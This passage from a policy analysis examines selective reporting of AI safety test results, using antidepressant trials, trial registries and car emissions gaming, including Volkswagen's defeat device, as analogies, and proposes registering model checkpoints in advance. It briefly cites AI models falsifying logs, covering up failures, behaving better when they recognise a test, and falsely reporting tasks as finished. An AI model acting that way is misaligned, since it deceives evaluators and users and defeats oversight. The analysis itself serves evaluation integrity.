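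Innocent reasons for silence weaken the inference. In the 60% example, if half of the good results also go unpublished because of security or lack of time, silence raises the probability only to 38%. Some developers also publish bad results, as Anthropic did with Apollo's advice against deploying the early Claude Opus 4. If developers published half of their bad results and all of their good ones, silence would raise the probability to 43%. A reader who assumes that every missing result is bad will often be wrong.

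*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only four of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) both evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Companies disclosed more about capabilities, which help to sell a model, than about risks, which could expose them to lawsuits. Because the other nine companies did not do both, a company that stays silent about risks hardly stands out.

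Developers also have options between full disclosure and silence. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), a study of how buyers judge AI systems with hidden flaws, notes that sellers can delay bad news or make important facts hard to find. It compares this with food labelling, where producers of healthier food tend to disclose voluntarily and others often do not, while mandatory labels also make bad attributes visible. A long system card can have the same effect as a voluntary label if the developer reports flattering tests in detail but omits the version numbers.

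### When a chosen result is more informative than a random one

Readers can sometimes learn more from a hand-picked result than from a random one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger sample with the same number of results drawn at random. Which set is more informative depends on the distribution of the random errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the selected results are always more informative for a reader who allows for the selection.

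The best of many draws from a bell curve is more predictable than a single draw. One run of the 200 assignments has a standard error of 2.12 points. The lowest of ten independent runs is too low by 3.3 points on average, but varies around that average by only about 1.25 points. A reader who knows that Alder picked the lowest of ten can add 3.3 points and get a more accurate estimate than a single unselected run would give.

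The formal condition concerns the reverse hazard rate, which is the height of the error distribution at a point divided by the share of the distribution below that point. Roughly, selection helps when extreme results bunch together as the number of runs grows, as they do under a bell curve. When they scatter more widely, the best of many runs may be a fluke, and a random run is more informative. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* asks the same question about exams, namely whether an examiner learns more by setting questions at random or by letting the candidate choose from a larger batch.

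Publishing all ten runs would be better than letting the developer pick one and correcting for the choice, since the average of all ten has a standard error of only 0.67 points. The correction also requires the true number of runs. If Alder reports two runs but did ten, the reader will add back 1.2 points instead of 3.3 and conclude that the rate is about 8%. The correction also works only when all the runs measure the same model. If Alder picked the best of ten different checkpoints and released another one, the reader could not work out how the released one behaves from knowing that ten were tested.

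## What clinical trials teach about selective reporting

To correct for a hand-picked result, a reader needs to know how many results there were to pick from. Outsiders rarely know this about AI tests, but they do for some medicines, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug can go on sale, has records of trials that never appeared in a journal. Researchers have used those records to measure how much selective reporting exaggerates a drug's benefit. Medicine also has about 20 years' experience with the main remedy, requiring researchers to describe a trial publicly before they know its results.

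### Missing trials, switched outcomes and favourable reanalysis

The simplest way to deal with disappointing trial results is to leave them unpublished. Doctors who search the journals then find mostly trials with favorable results.

Researchers can also publish the trial but switch its outcomes. An outcome is something they measure, such as a patient's score on a depression scale after eight weeks. Before the trial, they name one or more primary outcomes, which they will use to judge whether the drug worked, and usually several secondary ones. If the primary result is disappointing and a secondary one looks good, they can present the secondary one as the main result. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* defines switching broadly to include adding or removing a primary outcome and changing its metric or time frame.

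Switching outcomes works because each extra outcome, like each extra run, is another chance to get a good result by luck. A useless drug with a 5% chance of looking effective on each of ten independent outcomes has a 40% chance of looking effective on at least one.

Favourable reanalysis keeps the trial and the outcome but changes the calculation. For example, patients drop out of most trials, and researchers have to decide how to count them. They can use each dropout's last recorded score as the final score, or estimate the missing scores with a statistical model. Either method can be reasonable, but trying both and reporting the more favourable result is a form of best-of-N.

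### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records on 12 antidepressants with the published literature. Drug companies had tested these antidepressants against placebo in 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive and 24 negative. It considered the other 12 questionable, for instance because the drug failed on the primary outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones.

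| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 successes, or 94%. The FDA's figure was 51%. In the 11 articles that reported a failed trial as a success, the researchers highlighted another result as if it were the primary outcome. Nine of those articles left out the failed primary outcome.

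Turner and colleagues also measured effect size, here the average difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. The published effects were inflated for all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

Most of the increase probably came from omitting the unpublished trials. In the FDA's data, the average effect was 0.37 in published trials and 0.15 in unpublished ones. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the articles reported the remaining trials raised it to 0.41.

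Each drug still worked better than placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled all its trials, so selective reporting had exaggerated a real benefit. They could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so some of the trials they counted as unpublished had appeared in print. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so small size does not explain why they went unpublished.

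The comparison was possible because the FDA had the full list of trials. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support a drug application, and must set its methods of analysis in advance. It must then submit the results from those methods, along with raw data that FDA statisticians can check. A company can hardly drop a trial or swap an outcome without the FDA noticing. The public had much less access to this information, and for eight of the 12 drugs the researchers relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

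### Four newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and journals reported all of those accurately. Of the other 15, journals reported seven as failures, left six unpublished, and presented two together as a success. The share of trials not judged positive that were reported accurately rose to 47%, from 11% for the older drugs by the follow-up's slightly different count.

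The effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. That gap is half the earlier one, but the newer drugs also had smaller effects, so the journals still exaggerated the benefit by about a fifth, compared with a third before. The gap vanished when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. This is only limited reassurance, because the FDA tends to approve the doses that did well in trials.

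The drugs varied widely around this average. For the two drugs approved in 2013, the journals and the FDA agreed on every trial. Vilazodone, approved in 2011, had seven trials, two positive and five negative, but only the two positive ones appeared in journals.

Desvenlafaxine is a clear example of favourable reanalysis. Two of its trials failed under the planned analysis, but the published article pooled them and used a different method for dropouts, which produced a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same trials using the planned results, the effect was 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.28, so pooling alone would not have produced a significant benefit. The article did report the individual failures, but not until the fifth page of its results section, where a busy reader could easily miss them. Meta's disclosure in the phrase "experimental chat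 version" was similarly easy to miss.

### How registration works

Registration is meant to give the public something like the FDA's list. Before the first patient joins, the researchers file an entry on a public website such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government runs. The registry dates the entry, which gives the trial's purpose, design and locations, who can take part, and the primary and secondary outcomes.

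Researchers can amend a trial's registry entry while the trial is running. They may even change a planned outcome, which is sometimes sensible. CONSORT, a reporting guideline that hundreds of journals endorse, requires them to declare and explain any such change in the article. The registry keeps earlier versions of the entry, so anyone can compare the article with the version from before the trial began.

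The last step is to file summary results in the registry, whether or not a journal publishes them. US law sets the deadline at 12 months after the trial's primary completion date, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains.

Trial registration and results reporting took a long time to become compulsory. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish only trials registered in advance. Registrations rose by 73% within five months in 2005. The editors could require registration without a law because researchers needed to publish. A 2007 US law made registration and results reporting mandatory for many trials, but the detailed regulations took effect only in January 2017. According to the Bennett Institute's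 *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, an Oxford tracker of unreported trials, the law effectively applied only to trials due after January 2018.

The law lets researchers register up to 21 days after the first patient joins, although the Declaration of Helsinki, the main ethical code for medical research, calls for registration before the trial starts. The law also excludes phase 1 drug trials (early tests in small groups of people) and studies of behavioural treatments. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* estimates that most of the more than 500,000 studies on the site fall outside the law.

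### Heart trials before and after registration

If registration stops researchers from choosing their outcomes after seeing the results, fewer trials should succeed. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had been registered before publication, and only two (8%) found such a benefit.

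The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the trials' other outcomes. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure that was not the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), depending on whether those 12 include the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. That is very close to the earlier success rate.

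Kaplan and Irvin tested some other explanations. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so the new treatments did not face a harder comparison. Unpublished failures were also an unlikely explanation, since nearly all trials of this size are published. But Kaplan and Irvin say that a before-and-after comparison cannot establish the cause. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials.

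In their list of trials, 18 of the 25 later ones first received funding before 2000, the year the registry opened, so many must have been registered well after they began. Late registration can still constrain researchers who have not yet seen the results, but the original protocols or the institute's supervision may deserve some of the credit.

A low success rate is also normal for big trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials across medicine and found that 33 (about 28%) favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Compared with that rate, the 57% before 2000 looks too high, though 8% is still low. Registration probably explains part of the fall, but we can't tell how much from these trials.

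### Checking articles against the registry

Registration exposes a switched outcome only if somebody compares the registry entry with the article. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They took the outcomes that researchers had named before each trial began from a public protocol if there was one, and from the registry if not. They accepted any change that the article declared.

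The articles reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes correctly and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial. Fifty-eight trials had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The team wrote a correction letter for each of these trials, and the journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

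Some of the editors' objections were reasonable. Those at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* complained that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor choice. The first complaint has some force, because the team found one trial whose two registry entries and protocol each listed a different set of planned outcomes. The second doesn't count against COMPare, which accepted changes as long as they were declared. Both the *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said that they lacked space to report every planned outcome, but this is hard to reconcile with their publishing unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also argued that any interested reader could compare the planned and reported outcomes, though this took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.

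The 58 discrepancies include missing secondary outcomes that may not matter much, and the team deliberately did not judge whether a change made the treatment look better, so 58 is not a count of misleading conclusions. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review of eight studies on this question, in which switching favoured significant results in half of the trials.

### Late and missing results

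The latest figures suggest that many researchers ignore the duty to file results. The FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the US law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. On 30 March 2026, it sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to over 2,200 companies and researchers. Posted results are often late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to posting exceeded the one-year limit.

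When trial results go unreported, the FDA first sends a warning, then a formal notice, and after 30 days it can fine the offender up to $10,000 a day. But by mid-2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list showed only eight formal notices, the oldest from 2021, and no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that two more companies received letters that October. A company with an embarrassing result could reasonably conclude that it can withhold the result without penalty.

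European compliance is worse, at least in an early sample. Bruckner, in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, reports on the first 234 trials due to file results under an EU law that took effect in 2022. Researchers filed results on time for 116 trials and late for 20, and did not make substantive results public for the other 98. The team also found 47 "results" documents, apparently unchecked, that lacked data on a primary outcome, the number of participants, or both. EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) promises more reminders, better monitoring and public counts of filed results by the end of 2026.

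*Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites evidence that some researchers avoid the deadline for reporting results by leaving a finished trial marked "ongoing" indefinitely.

Reporting is much better for studies that the FDA has specifically asked for. When the FDA approves a drug, it often requires further studies or gets the company to promise them. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, a July 2026 news report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes research which found that companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs with such obligations, and had published the vast majority of the results. A likely reason is that the FDA knows exactly which studies to expect and the company still has a product to protect.

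### Applying the lessons to AI tests

Most parts of a clinical trial have a counterpart in AI testing, and each offers a similar opportunity for selection.

| Clinical trial | AI test | How selection can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Evaluation of one checkpoint | Test several checkpoints and report one |
| Primary outcome | Main metric, such as the rate of concealed failures | Promote another metric after seeing the scores |
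| Dose | Configuration, such as reasoning effort or token budget | Report only the setting that looks best |
| Rule for dropouts | Rule for refusals, cheating and broken runs | Choose the rule after seeing the scores |
| Registry | Dated list of checkpoints and planned tests | Leave a checkpoint off the list |

The rule for dropouts is probably the most neglected of these. METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and OpenAI's laboratory-knowledge score for GPT-6 Astra depended heavily on how OpenAI counted refusals. Both organisations published the alternative figures, so readers can see how much the rule matters. A less careful organisation could highlight one figure and put the others where few readers would look, much as the desvenlafaxine article did with its two failed trials.

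Suppose Alder and its evaluator write down in May that their main measure of Tern's honesty is the rate of concealed failures in 200 assignments, and that a refusal counts as neither a success nor a failure. If the system card then highlights how rarely Tern flatters its users, readers can see the switch. If the card doesn't mention the 200 assignments, readers can ask what happened to them, and can infer more from the omission because they know the test took place.

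COMPare's experience suggests that the plan should be short and precise. A vague entry such as "we will assess deception" would rule out almost nothing, and readers could spend hours trying to match it to a score.

### Where the comparison fails

A drug normally stays the same throughout its trial, and pharmacies later sell the same compound, so the drug's name is enough to identify what the researchers tested. An AI developer may keep training a model during and after a test, so the model's name doesn't identify which version was tested. A late training checkpoint of o3 falsified logs in almost every run, while the released version hardly ever did, so a developer that registered only "o3" could have reported either result without breaking any rule. An AI registry would have to record the checkpoint and configuration, and how they relate to the version in use.

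A bigger problem is that nobody outside a developer has a full list of its checkpoints. The FDA has a list of drug trials because companies need its approval to sell a drug, whereas outside testing of AI models was still voluntary when Brundage and colleagues surveyed it at the end of 2025. Trials are also hard to hide because they involve hospitals, ethics committees and often hundreds of patients. A developer can test a checkpoint overnight on its own servers without any outsider finding out. Nobody can therefore do for AI what Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants, and there is no reliable estimate of how many unfavourable safety tests go unpublished.

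Some of the medical rules would be useless for AI because AI development moves too fast. The 21-day grace period for registering a drug trial does limited harm, since a trial usually reveals little in its first 21 days. In that time, an AI developer could run an automated test on dozens of checkpoints and then register the one it liked. Trial results that arrive 12 months late may still help doctors, but by then an AI developer may have replaced the tested model several times.

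Drug companies and AI developers also hope for opposite results. A drug company wants to find an effect, so a small or careless trial usually works against it, because random variation can hide a real benefit. In a test for dangerous abilities, a small or careless test helps the developer, which hopes to find nothing. Registering a weak test in advance prevents switching but does not make the test stronger.

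AI safety testing is more like the reporting of side effects in medicine, because in both cases the company hopes to find nothing. Both antidepressant studies measured benefits but not side effects. Their 32% figure is good evidence that selection can distort a whole literature, but it can't be used to estimate the bias in AI safety results.

AI tests are much easier to repeat than clinical trials. Repeating an antidepressant trial means recruiting hundreds of new patients, so Turner and colleagues had to work from records up to 20 years old. An evaluator who suspects that a metric was switched can often rerun an automated test on the same checkpoint within days, if the developer has kept that checkpoint and grants access to it.

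## What vehicle emissions tests teach about chosen samples

Like AI developers and unlike drug companies, carmakers hope that a test will find as little as possible. European carmakers also supplied the test vehicle and chose many of the settings. Because many drivers record how much fuel their cars burn, researchers can measure how far the official results were from actual fuel use.

### One car stands for thousands

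Before selling a new model in Europe, a carmaker needs a national authority to certify that the model meets the rules, a procedure called type approval. The maker supplies a vehicle, and a laboratory runs it through a fixed pattern of speeds on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers under the wheels. The rollers resist the wheels to imitate air drag and friction. Engineers work out how much resistance to apply by letting a car coast down from high speed on a test track and timing how quickly it slows. A car that coasts well gets light resistance in the laboratory, so it burns less fuel there.

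The result then covers cars that nobody has tested. *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023) explains that under the old European test, a maker could extend one car's carbon dioxide (CO2) figure to similar cars that emitted up to 4% more. Many governments base car taxes on these figures, and since 2009 the EU has set legal limits on the average figure for each maker's new cars. Nearly all the carbon in fuel becomes CO2, so buyers can also take a low CO2 figure as a sign of low fuel bills.

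### Legal ways to lower the figure

The old test, the New European Driving Cycle, dated from the 1970s and gave carmakers a lot of freedom. A carmaker could pick and prepare the test car itself instead of taking one from a showroom. It also paid the laboratory, and it could choose which country's authority to apply to because approval in one EU country was valid in all of them.

The test settings also helped makers get lower emissions results. Suarez and colleagues note that makers did the coasting runs in optimised conditions, and that the official weight was lower than that of a real car with only the driver inside. Air conditioning and entertainment systems stayed off during the test. The rules also allowed some tolerance in the procedure and the instruments, and a maker could use all of it in its own favour.

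These freedoms probably explain most of the difference between laboratory and road. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) cites one estimate that the coasting figures accounted for more than a third of the difference, and another that tolerances and flexibilities during laboratory testing accounted for more than half. When independent organisations repeated the coasting runs, they measured more resistance than the makers had reported. Some of the remaining difference came from technology such as stop-start systems, which save more fuel in the test than in traffic.

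### The gap between laboratory and road

Most of the researchers on that report work at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which has tracked the problem since 2012. They combined fuel records for about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries, including drivers' online logs, company fuel cards and magazine road tests. Cars built in 2001 emitted about 8% more CO2 on the road than in the official test, and by 2017 the gap had grown to 39%.

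Over the same years, the official average for new cars fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, a drop of 30%. Adding the gap back to each figure gives about 184 and 165 grams, a drop of 10%. Nearly two-thirds of the official improvement therefore did not occur in real driving.

The size of the gap is less certain than its growth, because real-world fuel use depends on who is driving. When the Spanish website km77.com lowered the top speed in its road tests and moved them to a busier time of day, the gap shrank by 18 percentage points for 20 cars it tested both ways. But all 15 sources show the gap growing, and ICCT had already ruled out changes in driver behaviour as the explanation.

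The timing suggests that makers were responding to the rules. Official emissions fell by about 1% a year before the EU set binding limits and by about 3% a year afterwards. The gap tended to jump when a maker launched a redesigned model and so had to run the official test again. The gap stopped growing after 2015, once makers had met that year's target and the next was five years away. Tietge and colleagues offer other possible reasons for the pause, including that makers had already used all the flexibility the old test allowed.

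Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*, treat the growth in the gap as gaming, meaning that carmakers improved the measurement instead of what it was supposed to measure. In a Cato Institute summary of the research with the same title, they put the gap above 50% for 2014 models, higher than ICCT's estimate for any year. They conclude that about 65% of the gains in fuel economy since the policy began were false, very close to the share implied by ICCT's figures.

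More surprisingly, Reynaert and Sallee find in simulations that gaming usually benefits buyers, even when the false figures fool them. Gaming a test costs a maker less than building a more efficient car, and some of that saving lowers the price. The lower price tends to outweigh what buyers lose by choosing a car using false information and then paying more for fuel than they expected, but the extra emissions harm everyone else.

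If AI customers are in a similar position, they will put little pressure on developers to make safety tests representative. A customer may get a model sooner or at a lower price because the developer skipped a retest, while the victims of a cyberattack carried out with that model may never have used it.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

In 2013 the ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University to measure what European-made diesel cars emitted on American roads. The ICCT page *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes the plan. The team fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them over set routes in California. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. California's air regulator tested two of the cars on its dynamometer as well.

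The research was cheap. The engineers proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team.

The team measured nitrogen oxides, air pollutants that damage the lungs. Thompson, Carder and colleagues' *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (May 2014) reports the results. Two of the three cars were Volkswagens, and both passed in California's laboratory. On the road, however, one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

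Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a repair that made little difference. California's regulator kept testing, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed a defeat device, software that used signals such as steering wheel position to detect whether the car was on a test bench. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during tests and turned them down on the road.

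### A chosen car and a deceptive one

The fuel gap and the Volkswagen case are different problems, though they are often told as one story about cheating carmakers. A carefully prepared car really did use as little fuel as the old test showed, but the result was misleading because the car and the test conditions were unusual. Volkswagen's diesels would have passed even if the authorities had picked the cars at random, because the software was in all of them.

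A check that solves one problem can therefore miss the other.

| Check | Detects a specially chosen car or setting | Detects a car that recognises tests |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test of a car that the authority picks | Yes | No |
| Road test of a car that the maker supplies | Settings, but not the choice of car | Usually |
| Road test of a car that the authority picks | Yes | Usually |
| Fuel meters in customers' cars | Yes, for fuel | Yes, for fuel |

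Road tests usually catch defeat devices, but they can fail because they also have rules, such as limits on temperature and speed, which a carmaker could program a car to recognise. The West Virginia team had an advantage because Volkswagen's engineers had not prepared for its tests.

AI evaluators face both problems. Letting the evaluator pick the checkpoint doesn't stop a model from behaving better when it recognises a test, as GPT-6 Astra may have done when Apollo tested it. A test that looks exactly like real work might prevent that, but its results would still be misleading if the developer supplied a checkpoint that customers never get.

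### What Europe changed

Europe has since reformed the laboratory test, added a road test, told authorities to check cars already in use, and required fuel meters in new cars.

The new laboratory procedure, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure, became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later. It is longer and more demanding, and it counts the weight of optional equipment and a realistic load. Instead of assigning one figure to a whole family of cars, the laboratory tests the version that needs the most energy to drive and usually the version that needs the least, then calculates figures for the others by linear interpolation. If those two emit 140 and 120 grams per kilometre, a car whose energy demand is a quarter of the way from the lower to the higher gets 125. A maker can no longer declare a figure below the measured one.

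Since September 2019, most new cars have also had to pass a road test for nitrogen oxides, the pollutant in the Volkswagen case. There is no similar limit for fuel use on the road, although ICCT has asked for one.

Authorities now have to test cars that are already on the road and compare the results with the cars' certificates. If the official CO2 value is wrong, the authority must have the certificates corrected. According to the European Commission's *Cars and vans*, the Commission also takes the error into account when it calculates the maker's average. A 2018 law requires each country to carry out at least one general compliance check for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there the year before, and no fewer than five in total. For the 11.4 million cars in Suarez and colleagues' data for 2020, that would be about 285 checks a year. Only a fifth of the minimum has to include emissions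 tests, so fewer than 60 such checks would be required across all the models on sale.

The United States has done independent checks of this kind for much longer. In CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), Uwe Tietge credits them with making the American gap grow much more slowly than Europe's. That is plausible, but differences between the two regions' tests, taxes and cars may also have contributed.

The last reform depends least on anyone's choice of vehicles. New cars registered since 2021 have a meter that records lifetime fuel use and distance. Makers collect the readings wirelessly or when a car comes in for repair, and since 2023 countries have collected them at routine inspections if the owner agrees. The European Environment Agency publishes the results. Its latest dataset covers about 9 million cars and 900,000 vans first registered between 2021 and 2024.

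### How well the reforms worked

Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, analysed meter readings from about 8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023. Apart from plug-in hybrids, the cars emitted 18% more CO2 than their official figures in 2021 and 19% more in 2023. The gap under the old test had peaked at around 37%, so the new test roughly halved it. ICCT had predicted this in a 2015 press release, and warned that the new test might contain loopholes of its own and let the gap grow again.

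Even these readings are a sample that someone could misread. They cover 42% of the 2021 cars but only 13% of the 2023 ones, because newer cars have had fewer garage visits. Expensive models are also more likely to send their data wirelessly. The average gap for the 2023 cars is 22.9%, but it falls to 19.2% when each type of car is weighted by sales. The Commission's first report on the meters, which used an earlier and smaller batch of data, found gaps of 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*.

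The gap between test and road emissions is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on petrol. Their official figure assumes a certain share of electric driving, but drivers charge them much less than the formula assumes, so those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that 2024 cars averaged 145 grams per kilometre on the road, against 24 in the test. Ordinary combustion cars averaged 169. Transport & Environment campaigns against plug-in hybrids, but the readings come from the EU's own meters in 220,000 cars. The EU plans to correct the formula further in 2027, and in September 2026 carmakers were lobbying to cancel the change.

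Plug-in hybrids would have this gap even if the authority picked every test car and no car could detect a test, because the gap comes from a wrong assumption about how people use them. An AI evaluation can go wrong in the same way. If the evaluator tests a model at its default reasoning effort but most professional users raise it, the result describes a setting that matters less than it seems to.

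Between 2018 and 2023, the average official emissions of new cars fell by 28%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15%. Nearly all of the real reduction came from people buying electric cars. Among cars that burn fuel, official emissions fell by 16% and real ones by 1%. A better test made the figures more accurate, but carmakers could still meet a large part of their targets without matching cuts in real emissions.

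### When makers wanted high figures

In July 2018 the European Commission reported that carmakers were pushing some of their CO2 results up. They did this because a high starting point would make the EU's next targets easier to meet. The EU had proposed that emissions in 2025 be 15% below the 2021 level, as measured by the new test, rather than setting a fixed number of grams. The law still defines the target as a 15% reduction from 2021 (European Union, 2025).

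During the changeover, the same car had one figure from the old test and another from the new one. Makers had little to lose at the time by inflating the new figures, because compliance with their current targets still depended on the old test. Transport & Environment argued that makers could therefore aim for a low result on the old test and a high one on the new test without breaking the letter of the rules.

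Carmakers had two ways to inflate their emissions figures. The first was to make the engine burn extra fuel during the test. Wheels Within Wales' *EC say car makers are manipulating tests to save investments* reports that makers switched off the stop-start system, changed the gear-shift pattern and began with a depleted battery. The second was to declare a higher figure than they had measured. The new test's rules allowed this because they were written to prevent the expected abuse, declaring a figure below the measured value.

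Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* puts the effect at about 5% from the test settings and another 4.5% from the declarations. A car that really emitted 100 grams would then enter the baseline at about 110. A 15% cut from 110 leaves 93.5, so the maker would need to cut real emissions by only 6.5%. Both percentages come from a campaign group's account of Commission documents, and manufacturers denied any trickery, according to Müller (2018) for AFP. But because the EU set the target as a percentage cut from the baseline, manufacturers had an incentive to inflate that baseline.

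The EU responded by calculating the 2021 baseline from measured values instead of declared ones. This removed any gain from declaring a high value, but it was less effective against test settings that inflate the measured value. Suarez and colleagues list a correction for energy flowing into or out of the battery, which should cancel the effect of testing with a depleted battery, but none for a disabled stop-start system.

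So within a few years, the same companies had reasons to push the same kind of figure in opposite directions. An evaluator who expects every developer to want a low danger score could miss a reason to want a high one. Suppose a law required each new version of Tern to let through 15% fewer attacks than the last. Alder would gain by having outsiders test the current Tern with its weakest filters, because a worse score now would make the next target easier to meet, and the poor score would look like honesty. A fixed limit would remove that incentive, though Alder would then have the usual reason to want a good score.

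### What carries over to AI models

The fuel gap grew for over a decade through many small, legal choices, while the official test stayed the same. An estimate of how much AI developers' choices bias results today could likewise be out of date in a few years, especially if more comes to depend on passing the tests. AI test results have had few legal consequences so far, so the bias may be smaller now than it will become.

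Europe's practice of testing the extremes of a vehicle family would also be useful for AI. An evaluator could test the version with the loosest filters and highest reasoning effort that any customer can get, and treat the result as a cautious estimate for all other customers. Interpolating between the results for two versions would not work. A car's fuel use rises fairly steadily with the energy needed to move it, but an AI model's behaviour can change abruptly from one version to the next, as o3's did before its release.

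Nobody can apply the 39% or the 19% to AI either. A meter can record the true fuel consumption of every car, but no comparable meter exists for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. The nearest equivalent is a record of how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, and Anthropic found the rare cover-ups by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview this way. Such records can measure tendencies and failed safeguards, but a model may have a dangerous ability that no user has tried to draw out. The developer also holds the records, which contain customers' private conversations.

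The West Virginia team needed only ordinary cars, and Volkswagen could not tell which drivers were carrying measuring equipment. An AI evaluator can buy access to a public model just as easily, but the prompts go to the developer's servers, where the developer could recognise the account or change the model between tests. Models with downloadable weights are more like cars, because the evaluator can run a copy that the developer cannot watch or alter.

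Volkswagen's engineers also had to write the defeat device, so investigators could look for it in the software and prove what it did. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and researchers cannot yet read its weights as they would read a program. A difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use would therefore be good evidence that the test had failed, but not that the developer had cheated.

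Europe is also considering a remedy that needs no proof of cheating. The Commission must assess whether, from 2030, it could adjust each maker's CO2 results to cancel out any growth in the gap between test and road emissions. A maker that found a new way to lower its test results without lowering its road emissions would then gain nothing from it. AI regulators could copy this only for behaviours they can measure in use, such as how often a model falsely tells users that it has finished a task.

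## Register models in advance and let the evaluator choose

A regulator who distrusts a carmaker's test car can take another one from the road. AI evaluators can't do the same with checkpoints, because they don't know which ones exist. The developer has to list them first, before anyone knows which will test well. A protocol for this has five steps:

1. The developer logs every training run and checkpoint above a set threshold.
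2. It files a fingerprint of each checkpoint with a third party.
3. The developer and the evaluator write down the planned tests, metrics and pass marks.
4. The evaluator draws the checkpoints it will test.
5. The evaluator reports a result for every checkpoint it drew, or explains why there is none.

The evaluator always tests the release checkpoint and draws others from the remaining registered versions. Employees may already be using some of those versions inside the company. If several checkpoints closely related to the release checkpoint conceal failures, the release checkpoint's good score deserves closer scrutiny.

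### Log the runs and checkpoints

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries in which developers would file each model's architecture, size, computing power and training data with the government before public deployment. Officials would know which models were about to be released, but not which candidates the developer had tested and dropped. A registry has to include checkpoints as well to show how the developer chose among them.

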